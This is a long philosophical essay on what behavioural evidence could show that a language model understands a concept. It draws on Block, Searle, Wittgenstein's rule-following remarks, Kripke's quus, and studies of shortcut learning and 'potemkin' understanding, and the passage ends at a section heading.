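# What behavioural evidence would show that a language model understands a concept

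## What a test of understanding has to show, and why right answers are not enough

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It is built around an artificial neural network, a large set of simple arithmetical units whose connections carry adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers train the network on text, often trillions of words. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a second stage, in which developers train the network further on sample conversations and on human rankings of its replies. This stage turns the text-completion program into a chatbot such as ChatGPT. While processing an input, the network computes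 many intermediate numbers, called activations.

People who use or study language models often disagree about whether a model understands some concept, and the disagreement is old by the field's standards. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) reports a survey in which 480 language-processing researchers were asked whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. Of them, 51% said yes and 49% said no. Models have improved enormously since then, but that does not by itself settle the question, which was about what is possible in principle.

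In this dispute, a concept is whatever lets someone sort cases, draw inferences and go on to new cases in a certain way. We expect someone who understands the concept "haiku", for example, to say what a haiku is, pick one out from a page of short poems, write one, and explain why some other poem isn't one. We also expect them to cope with a case that nobody showed them, such as a line containing "fire", which some speakers pronounce with one syllable and others with two. People who have some of these abilities tend to have the others, so a teacher who has seen two or three of them usually assumes the rest.

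*How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), the abstract of a talk, points out that scientists have long asked the same question about infants, animals and patients with brain injuries, and have had to develop many clever tests to answer it. The abstract also suggests that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural system. It gives no data for this, but if the suggestion is right, we can't safely infer what a model understands from a sample of its answers, as a teacher does with a student.

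### Why people look for understanding at all

*Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) argues that we use the word "understanding", rather than simply counting right answers, because we can rarely count enough of them. Someone choosing a doctor or a pilot wants what Queloz and Beckmann call robust competence, a stable ability to succeed across many situations, including unfamiliar ones. A track record is a poor guide to this ability because it takes effort to collect, covers mostly routine cases, and can be the same for two people even if only one of them would still perform well in strange conditions.

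A novice driver may know to pull over when the temperature gauge is in the red. But a mechanic knows that the radiator cools the fluid that keeps the engine from overheating, and that a faulty thermostat can block the flow, so the mechanic can predict which repair will help. We can find this difference by asking each of them questions for a few minutes. On this account, the concept of understanding is a proxy that lets us quickly find out whose competence will hold up in new conditions, and so whom to trust and learn from.

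Queloz and Beckmann list the signs we go by. They are concise explanation from principles, accurate prediction of new data, success on hard problems not seen before, sensible answers to "what if" questions, and errors that follow a pattern. None of these, in their view, is what understanding consists in. To understand a domain is to possess a mental model of it, an internal representation that preserves the relations between the domain's parts and so helps to predict and compress data about it. They put compression in a formula. A model M compresses a body of data D if

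L(M) + L(D|M) < L(D)

where L(M) is the length in bits of a description of the model, L(D|M) is the length of whatever one must still write down once the model has made its predictions, and L(D) is the length of the raw data. A short rule plus a few corrections takes less space than a long list of observations.

Some philosophers would rather explain understanding without appealing to an inner state. Queloz and Beckmann cite Robert Brandom, for whom understanding is practical mastery, and Philipp Koralus, who thinks competence is what matters. Queloz and Beckmann reply that two people with identical records may differ in how their minds are organised, and that only one of them can be relied on in the next case. This is a good answer, but the inner difference then matters to us because it eventually affects what the person does, which concedes a lot to the other side.

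Queloz and Beckmann write that the signs are reliable because it is difficult, "at least for human agents", to produce all of them without the mental model. That qualification matters for language models, which have learned from a vast stock of human explanations. Of the five signs, a fluent explanation is probably the one a language model could most easily produce without the mental model.

### Two programs that predict a fall

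When a model does well on a test, its performance could be part of what understanding is or only a sign of it. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) ask for this distinction to be made in discussions of AI. Similarly, a thermometer reading of 39 degrees is evidence of a fever but not part of the fever. Researchers often leave open which role they think test performance plays, and Chen and colleagues use an invented example to show why this is a problem.

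Two programs predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. The first, LOOK-UP, holds a finite table of observations and returns the distance recorded for the time in question. On a certain assessment it is right for 83% of the inputs. The second, EQUATION, computes

d = 0.5 × g × t²

where t is the time in seconds and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. For one second it returns 4.9 metres, for two seconds 19.6, for three 44.1. The formula ignores air resistance, so EQUATION misses some distances that LOOK-UP has on record, and it scores 76%.

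Dr Benchmark thinks the program LOOK-UP understands falling objects better than the program EQUATION because LOOK-UP has the higher score. Dr Decode favours EQUATION because its internal structure captures something about how the distances come about. They agree on every measured fact, so running the same assessment again will not settle their disagreement.

Dr Decode holds a model-based account, on which understanding consists in a system's representations, algorithms or other internal properties. He therefore favours EQUATION, which contains an explicit representation of how distance depends on time, over LOOK-UP, which contains only pairs of numbers. He would do so even if the two programs scored the same on a test.

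Dr Benchmark holds an ability-based account, on which understanding consists in performance or patterns of behaviour. If the relevant ability is the score on this one assessment, the account favours LOOK-UP. But as Chen and colleagues observe, researchers who run a benchmark usually credit the model with something wider than the items in it. When asked about 2.5 seconds, a time that is not in the table, EQUATION returns 30.6 metres and LOOK-UP cannot answer. If the relevant ability includes generalising to new inputs, the ability-based account also favours EQUATION.

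An ability-based account therefore can't be used to grade a model until its defenders say which performances count, and they should do so before seeing the results. Defenders of the model-based account must likewise specify which internal properties matter, and a property can be present without being used. We would hesitate to say that a person understands Newton's law of gravitation if they kept misapplying it, even if a scan showed that their brain encoded the law. Evidence about internal properties is also often indirect. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read information off a model's activations, but Millière and Buckner stress that a successful probe shows only that the information is there. To show that the model uses it, researchers have to alter the activations and check whether the output changes as expected.

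Chen and colleagues add two requirements that one might place on either account. The first is that the ability or the inner model must have come from the right kind of contact with its subject. LOOK-UP does rather well on this if its entries record real falls through air, although it then has a claim to understand those falls and hardly gravity. The second is subjective experience, which doesn't readily settle whether either of the two short programs understands.

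They leave the choice among these accounts open and recommend that anyone claiming "S understands T" first say what S and T are, then say which notion of understanding they mean, then check that the evidence suits that notion and is broad enough to support the claim. For EQUATION, this narrows "understands falling objects" to something like "understands how compact objects fall when air resistance is negligible". With language models, S is as hard to specify as T. It may be language models as a class, one trained model with its weights frozen, that model with access to tools or to a person's step-by-step prompts, or the model and the person treated as a unit. A result about a model and a person as a unit is weak evidence about language models as a class.

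### A machine with every answer stored

LOOK-UP was easy to catch because its table had gaps, but the philosopher Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined a table without any. He was arguing against the view that conversational intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. Block supposes that a large team lists every such conversation in which one party's contributions are all sensible, and stores the list in a machine. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the interrogator replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence from one of them.

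This machine was built to have the capacity in question, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, some member of the team thought of it. Block concludes that behaviour, actual or potential, is never enough for intelligence, and that how the behaviour comes about also matters.

Block argues that this is consistent with the ordinary meaning of "intelligent". He gives the example of a chess player who plays two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly by copying each one's moves against the other. We stop admiring the player when we learn the method. Block would also call Martians intelligent even if their mental machinery differed from ours throughout. He excludes one sort of processing and admits that he cannot say in any detail what the right sorts have in common.

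Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that the reason is its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. It can only deliver what others have given it to say, like a suitor reciting verses that a friend whispers to him. If he is right, the example does not refute behaviourism. However, his reply depends on a broad notion of behaviour that includes where the words came from, which someone who sees only the transcript cannot tell.

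A more practical reply is that nobody could build the table. There are 10²⁰ strings of twenty digits, so a table for adding any two of them would need 10⁴⁰ entries, one for each ordered pair. A device that wrote down a billion billion answers every second would need some 300 trillion years to finish, and the universe is about 14 billion years old. The method taught in primary school gives the same answers with a hundred one-digit sums and a rule for carrying. A table for conversation would be even larger. If an interrogator has only a thousand sensible things to type at each turn, twenty turns give 10⁶⁰ possible sequences, and the Earth contains roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms.

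Block expected readers to find his sense of "in principle possible" strange. The size of the table hardly matters for his purpose, because he is asking what intelligence consists in, and an impossible machine can still be a counterexample to a definition. But it matters a great deal when testing a real system. Suppose a model had seen ten trillion different worked sums of two twenty-digit numbers in training. The chance that a randomly drawn pair was among them would be one in 10²⁷. A run of correct answers to random sums of this length therefore rules out a stored table, although it leaves open what procedure produced them. Millière and Buckner similarly conclude that language models in general are not machines like Block's, because although they memorise some passages word for word, their capacity to memorise is limited and they demonstrably produce text that is absent from their training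 data.

### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, John Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in more symbols, and he follows the rules and passes symbols back. Unknown to him, the batches contain a story and some questions about it. The story might be about a man who orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying, and a question might be whether he ate it. The symbols Searle returns are answers as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. He argues that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so it understands no Chinese either, and that running a program can therefore never be sufficient for understanding.

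Searle's conclusion is much broader than Block's, because Block objected to one way of producing answers and Searle objects to any that consists only in following formal rules. It therefore doesn't help Dr Decode's case, since EQUATION's formula is also a formal rule, and Searle says outright that his adding machine understands nothing.

One of the replies Searle collected from researchers in artificial intelligence, the systems reply, holds that the man in the room is only a part, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. Defenders may say that he now contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle objects that the only reason to think the second understands anything is that it gives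 the right answers, and whether right answers are enough is what is in dispute. The objection is fair, but Searle's own argument assumes that the man would be aware of any understanding of Chinese in him, which the systems reply never claimed.

In the robot reply, the program has a camera and limbs. Searle says that the man inside would only receive and send more symbols, without knowing that some came from a camera and others moved an arm. In the brain-simulator reply, the program copies the firing of neurons in a Chinese speaker's head. Searle replaces the neurons with water pipes and has the man turn the valves. He argues that such a simulation copies the form of what the brain does but not its causal power to produce understanding. He calls that power a biological matter to be investigated but does not say what it is, and many readers will find the argument incomplete for that reason.

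According to the other-minds reply, we know that other people understand only from their behaviour, so if a computer behaves as they do, we must treat it alike. Searle answers that he is asking what we attribute to people when we say that they understand, not how we know that they do. This is again the distinction between constitution and evidence. He also grants that if a robot's behaviour matched a human being's over a large range, it would be rational to credit it with a mind until we learned that a formal program accounted for what it did. Block likewise accepts that we normally judge intelligence by inputs and outputs, and insists only that this can mislead. Behaviour can therefore still be evidence of understanding even if both arguments succeed completely.

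### Performance, competence and shortcuts

The strength of the evidence depends on the test, because a system's performance (what it does on one occasion under particular conditions) may not match its competence (what it is able to do). A model may have the competence but fail because the format of a question gets in the way. It may also pass without the competence because the test items, or close variants of them, were in its training data, or because its developers tuned it to that benchmark.

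A model may also pass a test by using a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on the test but isn't the rule the test was meant to measure. Mitchell and Krakauer describe an early case involving a benchmark in which the model reads a short argument and chooses which of two statements fits it. For example, an argument that felons should be allowed to vote mentions someone who stole a car at 17, and the statements are that grand theft auto is a felony and that it is not. BERT, a language model from before the chatbot era, came close to human performance on such items. Researchers then noticed that certain words in the statements, including "not", helped to predict which one was correct. When they altered the items so that these words no longer helped, BERT's performance fell to roughly the level of guessing.

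Mitchell and Krakauer also raise a broader worry. Models trained on billions or trillions of words can pick up correlations that no person would notice, so perhaps every test contains some that would allow near-perfect scores without humanlike understanding. They wonder whether "shortcut" would still be the right word in that case. A worry this general is compatible with any score, so no score can count for or against it. It becomes useful when someone names a rival rule the model might be using and finds inputs for which that rule and the intended one give different answers. The rewritten BERT items are inputs of this kind, as are the question about 2.5 seconds and random twenty-digit sums.

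Tests designed for people seldom rule out other ways of reaching the right answers, because their designers already know a good deal about how people go wrong. A law graduate who passes the bar exam has usually acquired the wider knowledge and abilities that the exam only samples. Chen and colleagues note that GPT-4, now an old model, scored in the top 10% on that exam, but that its score may not reflect the ability to generalise that the exam assesses in humans. The same caution applies to keystone questions, a small set that a person can answer correctly only if they understand a concept. Someone has to check whether so few answers are also enough to show understanding in a model. Even a careful check excludes only the rival rules its designers thought of, because any finite list of answers fits more than one rule. Ludwig Wittgenstein illustrated this with a pupil learning to continue a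 series of numbers.

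## Wittgenstein's pupil: continuing a number series

Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951) was an Austrian philosopher who taught at Cambridge. His *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) is a book of numbered remarks, many of them written as an argument with an imagined objector. In remarks 143 to 155, and again from 179 onwards, he asks what it is to understand a rule, and his main examples are people writing down numbers.

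In Wittgenstein's simplest example, a teacher writes out the figures 0 to 9, a pupil copies them, and the teacher waits to see whether the pupil can continue alone. If the pupil writes the figures in a random order, he hasn't understood. If he writes 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, he is making a systematic mistake, and we are inclined to say he has misunderstood. Wittgenstein remarks that no sharp line separates the two kinds of mistake. One success in a hundred attempts is too few to show that the pupil has mastered the system, but there is no particular number of correct figures, such as fifty or a hundred, that he must reach before the teacher may say he has.

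The objector insists that understanding the system can't consist in continuing it up to this or that number. He says that this is only applying one's understanding, and that the understanding itself is a state that is the source of the correct use. Most people would probably agree with him, and Queloz and Beckmann's mental model is a recent version of the same idea. Wittgenstein responds by looking for the state.

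### "Now I can go on"

In Wittgenstein's example, A writes down the numbers 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while B watches and tries to find the law of the series. Suddenly B says "Now I can go on". It looks as if something has just appeared in B, and that it must be the understanding. Wittgenstein describes several things that may have happened.

B may have been trying out formulas. By the time A had written 19, B had found n² + n − 1, which gives 1, 5, 11 and 19 for n = 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the next number, 29, confirmed it. Or, without thinking of a formula, B may have looked at the differences between neighbouring numbers, found 4, 6, 8, 10, and seen that he had to add 12 next. Or he may simply have recognised the series, as most of us would recognise 1, 3, 5, 7, 9. Or he may have said nothing and carried on writing, with at most a faint feeling that this was easy. In a later remark, nothing occurs to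 B except the words "Now I know how to go on", and he does continue the series.

Understanding the series is not the same as having the formula occur to you, because either can happen without the other. A child who has seen "n² + n − 1" on a classroom poster might think of it at just the right moment without knowing that n stands for a number's place in the series, and so have no idea that the next number is 41. The B who worked from the differences understands the series but never thought of the formula.

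The same is true of the other candidates. Someone may notice the differences 4, 6, 8, 10 and not see what to do with them. Plenty of people feel that the series is easy and then write down the wrong number. Each of these experiences can occur without understanding, and understanding can occur without any one of them, so none of them is the understanding. They are still characteristic of it, since people who understand a series have very often thought of a formula or noticed a pattern of differences.

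The objector can still claim that understanding is a hidden process behind all the cases. Wittgenstein asks why this process should be the understanding, even if we found it. If scanners showed the same pattern of brain activity in everyone who went on to write 41, this would be an interesting discovery about people who understand the series. But to make it, the researchers must already have sorted those who understood from those who didn't by looking at what people wrote.

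Wittgenstein also points out that a pain can last all day without a break, and we can ask when it eased. We say "I have understood this word since yesterday", but hardly "continuously since yesterday". It would be silly to ask whether a chess player knows how to play all the time or only while making a move, because "know" and "understand" behave more like "can" and "is able to" than like "is in pain". This is what Wittgenstein means when he says that understanding is not a mental process, though some mental processes are characteristic of it.

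I don't see a good answer to Wittgenstein's argument against the idea that understanding is a conscious episode. His argument is weaker against the idea that it is an unconscious state, because one hidden state could in principle produce the formula in one person and the feeling of ease in another. Wittgenstein hasn't ruled out such a state, but he has shown that anyone who believes in one must explain what would entitle us to call it understanding.

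### What the circumstances contribute

B is right to say "Now I can go on" when the formula occurs to him, even if its occurring to him isn't his understanding. Wittgenstein explains that the circumstances justify him. B has learned algebra and used such formulas before, and when one came to mind he was usually able to continue the series. The child with the poster lacks this background, so the same formula wouldn't justify the child in saying it. B's words are more like a signal than a report on his background, and we judge whether he gave the signal correctly by what he does next, for example whether he writes 41, 55, 71.

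The remarks on reading, which come in the middle of this discussion, make the role of circumstances easier to see. A man who wants to pass as a reader of Russian memorises one sentence and recites it with his eyes on the page. Another man, who reads fluently, has taken a drug and reads out an unfamiliar text with the sensation of reciting something he knows by heart. We would say that the first man isn't really reading, although his performance is flawless, but we would not say this of the second, whatever he feels. So one flawless performance does not establish the ability. A tester can expose the first man by giving him a different sentence, and the same method works on a language model whose training text contained the test.

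In remark 149 Wittgenstein considers the view that knowing the alphabet is a state of an apparatus, perhaps the brain, that explains why the person can recite it. He objects that there ought then to be two different criteria for the state, what the apparatus does and how it is built, and that we must be able to find out how it is built without relying on what it does.

A car battery shows why we need both a behavioural test for a state and a separate check. We can tell that a battery is charged by starting the engine or by putting a voltmeter across its terminals. Because the voltmeter reading doesn't depend on starting the engine, "the engine started because the battery was charged" is informative and could turn out to be false. If starting the engine were our only test, we would be saying only that the engine started because it was in a condition to start. When Wittgenstein was writing,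 nobody could examine a brain and find the alphabet in it, so "he can recite the alphabet because he is in the state of knowing it" was empty in the same way.

The situation is better with a language model, because researchers who have its weights can inspect its construction as closely as they like. They can therefore use remark 149 as a specification. Anyone who says that understanding addition is an internal state of a network should describe how to recognise that state without looking at the network's answers, then check whether it is present when the answers are right and absent when they are wrong.

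### Criteria, symptoms and families

Some of our grounds for saying that a person understands are more closely tied to the meaning of "understand" than others. In notes he dictated to his Cambridge students in the early 1930s, Wittgenstein called the closer kind criteria and the other kind symptoms. Suppose that medicine defines angina (then a name for a throat infection) as an inflammation caused by a particular bacillus. A doctor who says that a man has angina because the bacillus is in his blood is giving a criterion, because the bacillus is part of the definition. If she says it because his throat is inflamed, she is giving a symptom, which experience has shown to go with the bacillus. The claim that everyone with an inflamed throat has angina is a hypothesis and might be false, while the same claim about everyone with the bacillus only repeats the definition.

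Wittgenstein adds that doctors often couldn't say which signs are criteria and which are symptoms, and that a sign can change from one to the other as medicine develops. He doesn't think this is a defect. The word "understand" is at least as loose as the name of a disease. Continuing the series correctly is a criterion of understanding it, because someone who didn't see why this counts in B's favour would not know what we mean by the word. Thinking of the formula is closer to a symptom, since we learn from experience that people who think of a formula can usually apply it. A pattern of brain activity would also be a symptom, at least at first. But unlike the bacillus, a criterion of understanding can mislead us on a given occasion, as it does with the man and his one Russian sentence.

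How far we can trust a symptom of understanding depends on the experience that supports it. That experience is of people, so a symptom we can rely on in a pupil may mislead us about a language model.

There is also more than one criterion. Wittgenstein says that we use "read" for a family of cases and apply different criteria for it in different circumstances. His best-known example of such a family is the word "game". Chess has winners and losers, but a child's game of throwing a ball against a wall and catching it has neither. Patience has no opponent. Board games, card games and ball games have overlapping likenesses, as members of a family do in build, features and gait, but no single feature is common to them all. Wittgenstein calls these likenesses family resemblances.

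Stokhof (2025), in *On Travelling Concepts*, extends this picture of understanding to generative AI. He observes that understanding comes in degrees and is relative to a comparison class. We say that a pupil understands calculus well for a high-school student, but we would expect something different of an engineer, and something different again of a mathematics professor. Understanding also depends on many other connected abilities. Stokhof's watch reminds him every hour to stand up, even when he is ill and ought to stay in bed. It responds perfectly reliably to the time of day, but not to whether standing up is a good idea. We judge whether someone understands a situation from a whole range of things they do about it, and Stokhof concludes that it makes little sense to treat whether a generative AI system understands as a yes-or-no question.

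### The pupil who writes 1004

Remark 185 raises a problem for treating behaviour as evidence of understanding, even though behaviour has so far seemed more reliable than inner processes. The pupil has learned to obey orders of the form "add n", and the teacher has tested him on numbers up to 1000. When she asks him to continue the series "add 2" beyond 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. She tells him to look at what he has done, but he doesn't see the problem and says that he went on in the same way. Perhaps he naturally takes "add 2" to mean that the steps grow by two after every thousand, so that he should count in twos as far as 1000, in fours from there to 2000, and in sixes over the next thousand. Every answer he gave before 1000 fits both his rule and the teacher's.

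Nothing here depends on small numbers or a lazy teacher. Take B's series again, and consider the formula

n² + n − 1 + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5)

For the first five places, one of the brackets is zero, so the formula gives 1, 5, 11, 19, 29, as before. For n = 6 it gives 41 + 120 = 161. With more brackets, we can make a rival formula that matches B's for the first thousand places and differs at the next.

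The American philosopher Saul Kripke turned this into a general sceptical problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose that you have never yet added numbers as large as 57. Kripke defines a function that he calls "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Suppose you are asked for 68 + 57 and answer 125. Kripke imagines a sceptic who objects that by "plus" you have always meant quus, a function that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5, so to go on as before you must answer 5. The objection is plainly absurd, but it is hard to find a fact about you that refutes it. Your past answers all fit quus if you have never added numbers this large. If you recall telling yourself that to add is to count two heaps together, the sceptic will ask how you know what you meant by "count". A disposition to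 answer 125 doesn't settle the matter either, because you are also disposed to make mistakes, you have no disposition to answer when the numbers are too long to take in, and what you would say can differ from what you ought to say. Kripke concludes that no fact about you, inner or outer, makes it the case that you meant plus. Instead, a community credits people with addition when their answers agree with everyone else's often enough.

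The main reply to Kripke, made by John McDowell among others, is that Wittgenstein had already rejected the assumption behind the problem. In remark 201, Wittgenstein states the paradox and calls it a misunderstanding. It arises if we suppose that grasping a rule always means interpreting it. An interpretation is just another form of words, so it can also be interpreted in various ways, and the regress never ends. He concludes that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that shows itself in what we call following the rule and going against it in actual cases. For example, a walker who comes to a signpost usually goes where it points without interpreting it, because there is a custom of using signposts and she has learned to follow them.

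In *Wittgenstein's Remarks on Technology and Mental Mechanisms*, Raleigh reports that McDowell thinks little more can be said about why one continuation accords with a rule and another doesn't. Raleigh thinks we can say somewhat more. On his view, 1002 is the right thing to write after 1000 at least partly because writing it belongs to a wider practice of counting, which has a recognisable use and in which people accept correction from others.

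I find this reply convincing as an account of what makes 1002 correct. But it doesn't tell the teacher which rule her pupil is following, and she can only find that out by collecting evidence. She can ask him for the case where the rival rules give different answers. She can also look at related activities, such as splitting sums into tens and units. Someone who applied quus directly to 68 and 57 would get 5. If he split the numbers first, he would get 60 quus 50 = 5 and 8 quus 7 = 15, and then 5 quus 15 = 20. With ordinary addition, both methods give 125. A sceptic can always reinterpret the splitting, the counting and the giving of change to fit his hypothesis, but the more he has to reinterpret, the less reason we have to take it seriously.

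Wittgenstein compares the pupil who writes 1004 to someone who naturally responds to a pointing gesture by looking from the fingertip back towards the wrist. Most children can learn from a few examples because they share many natural reactions with their teachers. A neural network may not share these reactions, so it could realistically learn a rule that agrees with ours on everything we happened to test but differs elsewhere.

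### An order to do a backflip

Before ChatGPT existed, Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021) used family resemblance in *The Singleton Fallacy* to attack the arguments then current against language models. The title refers to the assumption that language, meaning and understanding are each a single uniform thing that language models cannot obtain. They found this assumption, for example, in the work of Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who had defined understanding as pairing an expression with the correct meaning and argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn to do this.

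Sahlgren and Carlsson consider the instruction "perform a backflip and land in a split". Someone might show that they understand it by using the expression correctly in an essay about acrobatics, pointing to a gymnast doing the move, drawing a picture, or trying it themselves, even if they fall over. If they swear at us or leave the room, we may hesitate to credit them with understanding, unless we meant the instruction as an insult, in which case their reaction shows that they understood it.

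Even a single noun can be understood in several ways. Suppose someone carrying a heavy load walks up to a door and calls out "door!". A bystander who answers "yes, it is" knows what a door is but has missed the point. One who takes the load instead of opening the door has, strictly speaking, misinterpreted the request but has still helped. Sahlgren and Carlsson distinguish four types of understanding here: structural (using the expression coherently with other expressions), referential (identifying the thing in the world), social (grasping what the speaker wants) and, with slight hesitation, performative (carrying out the action). They say that a model trained on text has only the structural type, and they see no theoretical reason why this should not count as real understanding.

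I think they are right that a model's inability to do a backflip is no evidence that it fails to understand the word, since most of us understand it and can't do one either. But people can also commit the same fallacy in a model's favour. Anyone who reads a chatbot's good essay on acrobatics and infers that the system would recognise a backflip in a video is treating understanding as one thing and the essay as a sample of it. If there are four types of understanding, each needs its own evidence, and someone who credits a model with understanding "backflip" should say beforehand which type they mean.

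Sahlgren and Carlsson go further and claim that, as language systems become more capable, the question of whether they truly understand becomes redundant. They argue that if real understanding makes no difference to what a system does, we needn't be concerned with whether the system has it. They imagine a robot doorman that hears "door!", sees the boxes in the visitor's arms and opens the door, and they think it would be strange to deny that it understood. I agree, if the robot also responds appropriately when a visitor calls "door!" because a child is about to trap her fingers in it. But the general claim doesn't follow from family resemblance. Understanding can have many signs without any one of them being sufficient, and a lack of understanding that hasn't affected test results so far may affect later ones.

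### When the ability goes and the understanding stays

If a mathematician who understands the series 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 has a stroke and can no longer speak or write, she probably still understands it. This looks like a counterexample to any view that connects understanding with abilities as closely as Wittgenstein's does.

Wittgenstein himself discusses a milder case, in which B says that he can go on but hesitates and fails when he tries. He says that in some cases we shall say B was wrong, and in others that he was able to go on but no longer is. If a loud noise startled B and he continues correctly once he has calmed down, we will say that he could do it all along. If he is still stuck the next day and can tell us nothing about the series, he was wrong. "I can" is usually short for something more specific. Wittgenstein's example is "I can walk, as far as the state of my legs is concerned",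 which remains true when the speaker has no time for a walk.

The variety of signs also helps with the mathematician. She can't write 41, but perhaps she can nod when somebody else writes it and frown at 161. Every outward sign disappears only if she is completely paralysed. A defender of the ability view will then say that she would continue the series if the paralysis lifted. An opponent will reply that something about her now must make this true, and that it can only be something inside her. I think the opponent is right about that, but the only description anyone has offered of this inner something is that it would enable her to continue the series.

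A language model's performance can also fall short of its competence. If a developer's software cuts off every reply after one character, the model can't produce "41", even though the underlying network is unchanged. But anyone who says that a model understands and merely can't show it should name the conditions under which it would, because otherwise no result could count against the claim.

### The inner model as an explanation

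A more serious opponent holds that understanding is the inner model, and that the ability is its effect. Raleigh's example is Jerry Fodor, an American philosopher who argued that thinking consists in operations on inner symbols that combine according to a grammar. This hypothesis would explain how people with finite brains can understand endlessly many sentences they have never heard before. Similarly, a formula in B's head would explain why he can write the sixth number, the seventh and the thousandth, whereas saying that he has the ability to write them explains nothing.

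Wittgenstein's attitude to such explanations was mixed, as Raleigh shows. In the early 1930s he was willing to suppose that physiological processes might correspond to thoughts, and that experiments might establish this. But in the *Investigations* he sometimes writes as if the mechanisms we imagine behind reading were only a convincing picture. If he meant that inner mechanisms don't matter, he was wrong. As Raleigh points out, dyslexia researchers study the inner causes on which fluent reading depends.

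But a mechanism alone can't determine what counts as getting it right. Raleigh discusses a passage in which Wittgenstein compares the mind to a pianola, a piano that plays itself from a roll of punched paper. The holes in the roll seem to contain the tune, but if the pianola is in bad condition, they produce hisses and bangs. We then want to count only how a pianola in good condition would respond, but to know which condition is good, we must already know what the holes are supposed to mean. Likewise, if we found a mechanism in the pupil's head that produced 1004 after 1000, examining it alone wouldn't tell us whether it was a broken device for adding 2 or a working device for following the pupil's own rule.

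Fodor recognised this and added a separate theory of how inner symbols get their reference. Ruth Millikan offered another, explicitly as an answer to Wittgenstein, in which the correct working of a mechanism depends, roughly, on what it was selected to do. Her account is hard to extend to language models by putting training in the place of natural selection, because training rewards predicting the next token, and all the rules that predict the training text equally well earn the same reward.

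Robert Brandom, whose view Queloz and Beckmann reject, holds that to understand a concept is to have practical mastery of its use in giving and asking for reasons. He contrasts a person who says "that's red" with a parrot that has learned to squawk the same words at red things. The parrot may sort colours as reliably as the person, but the person also knows what follows from the claim (that the thing is coloured) and what it rules out (that it is green all over), and can defend the claim or withdraw it when challenged. In Brandom's terms, speakers undertake commitments, have or lack entitlement to them, and keep score of one another's commitments and entitlements.

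Suppose one pupil uses the formula and another uses the differences, and both can continue the series, correct somebody else's mistakes and explain why 40 can't be the next number. On Brandom's view, both understand the series, and whatever goes on inside them explains how they manage it. Someone who thinks understanding consists in having an inner model will want to agree that both understand. But the pupils have different things in their heads, so he must say that they have the same model at some more abstract level. The obvious reason to call it the same model is that it lets them do the same things. The standard of understanding then seems to come from the practice and not from the inner model.

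Brandom's view also has a weakness, because mastery covers cases that nobody has tried yet. Queloz and Beckmann are right to care about the inner model for those cases. The inner model can be excellent evidence of understanding, and a good explanation of it, without being what we mean by "understanding".

### Can behaviour alone admit a machine to the practice?

Brandom's conditions lead some readers of Wittgenstein to a conclusion that would make behavioural tests of models irrelevant. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) argues that conversation between people and language models is a new type of language-game, Wittgenstein's term for an activity that includes the use of words. On this view, only people decide whether a model's output is correct, are accountable for it, and give it whatever standing it has. The model undertakes no commitments and loses nothing when it is wrong.

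Fenoglio insists that this would not change if models became more capable. The criterion for taking part in the practice, he writes, is "not behavioral but positional". A participant is someone whom others can challenge and sanction, and who bears the consequences. He says outright that no behavioural evidence could meet this criterion, but leaves open whether future institutions might give artificial systems such a position.

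The difference he identifies is real, because when a chatbot withdraws a claim, nobody holds it to the withdrawal the next day. But this difference concerns responsibility, not whether the system can sort cases, draw inferences and go on to new cases as someone with the concept would. His argument also fits awkwardly with Wittgenstein's starting example. The teacher there watches what her pupil writes, and when he has got it right often enough, she treats him as someone who can count. She doesn't first give him a position in the practice of counting and then conclude that he understands.

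Raleigh reads Wittgenstein as more open to machines, and as asking for something observable. In one remark, Wittgenstein imagines a calculating machine that came into existence by accident and produces the product of 25 and 20 when an animal walks over its keys. He hesitates to call this calculating, because it is essential to mathematics that its signs also have a use outside mathematics. In another remark, he imagines people whose speech-like sounds have no regular connection with what they do, and he denies that there is enough regularity to call this a language. By this standard, even a long column of correct sums is weak evidence that a system understands addition. The evidence is stronger if the system also notices that a bill is wrong, gives the right change and can say how many chairs to fetch when six more guests arrive.

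## Defining a concept and then failing to use it

Researchers asked GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, what an ABAB rhyme scheme is. It answered correctly that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. They then asked it to fill in the missing last word of the third line of a four-line poem so that the poem followed the scheme. The other three lines ended in "out", "frost" and "lost", so the missing word had to rhyme with "out". GPT-4o chose "soft". When they asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it answered no.

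Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, call this kind of failure a potemkin, after the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. They believe that no human would give this combination of answers. That is a little strong, because a tired person looking at the wrong line might write "soft", which in many accents has the same vowel as "frost" and "lost", and then agree that it doesn't rhyme with "out". We would still expect such slips to be rare in someone who can explain the scheme. Mancoridis and colleagues set out to measure how common they are in language models.

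### Why a short exam works for people

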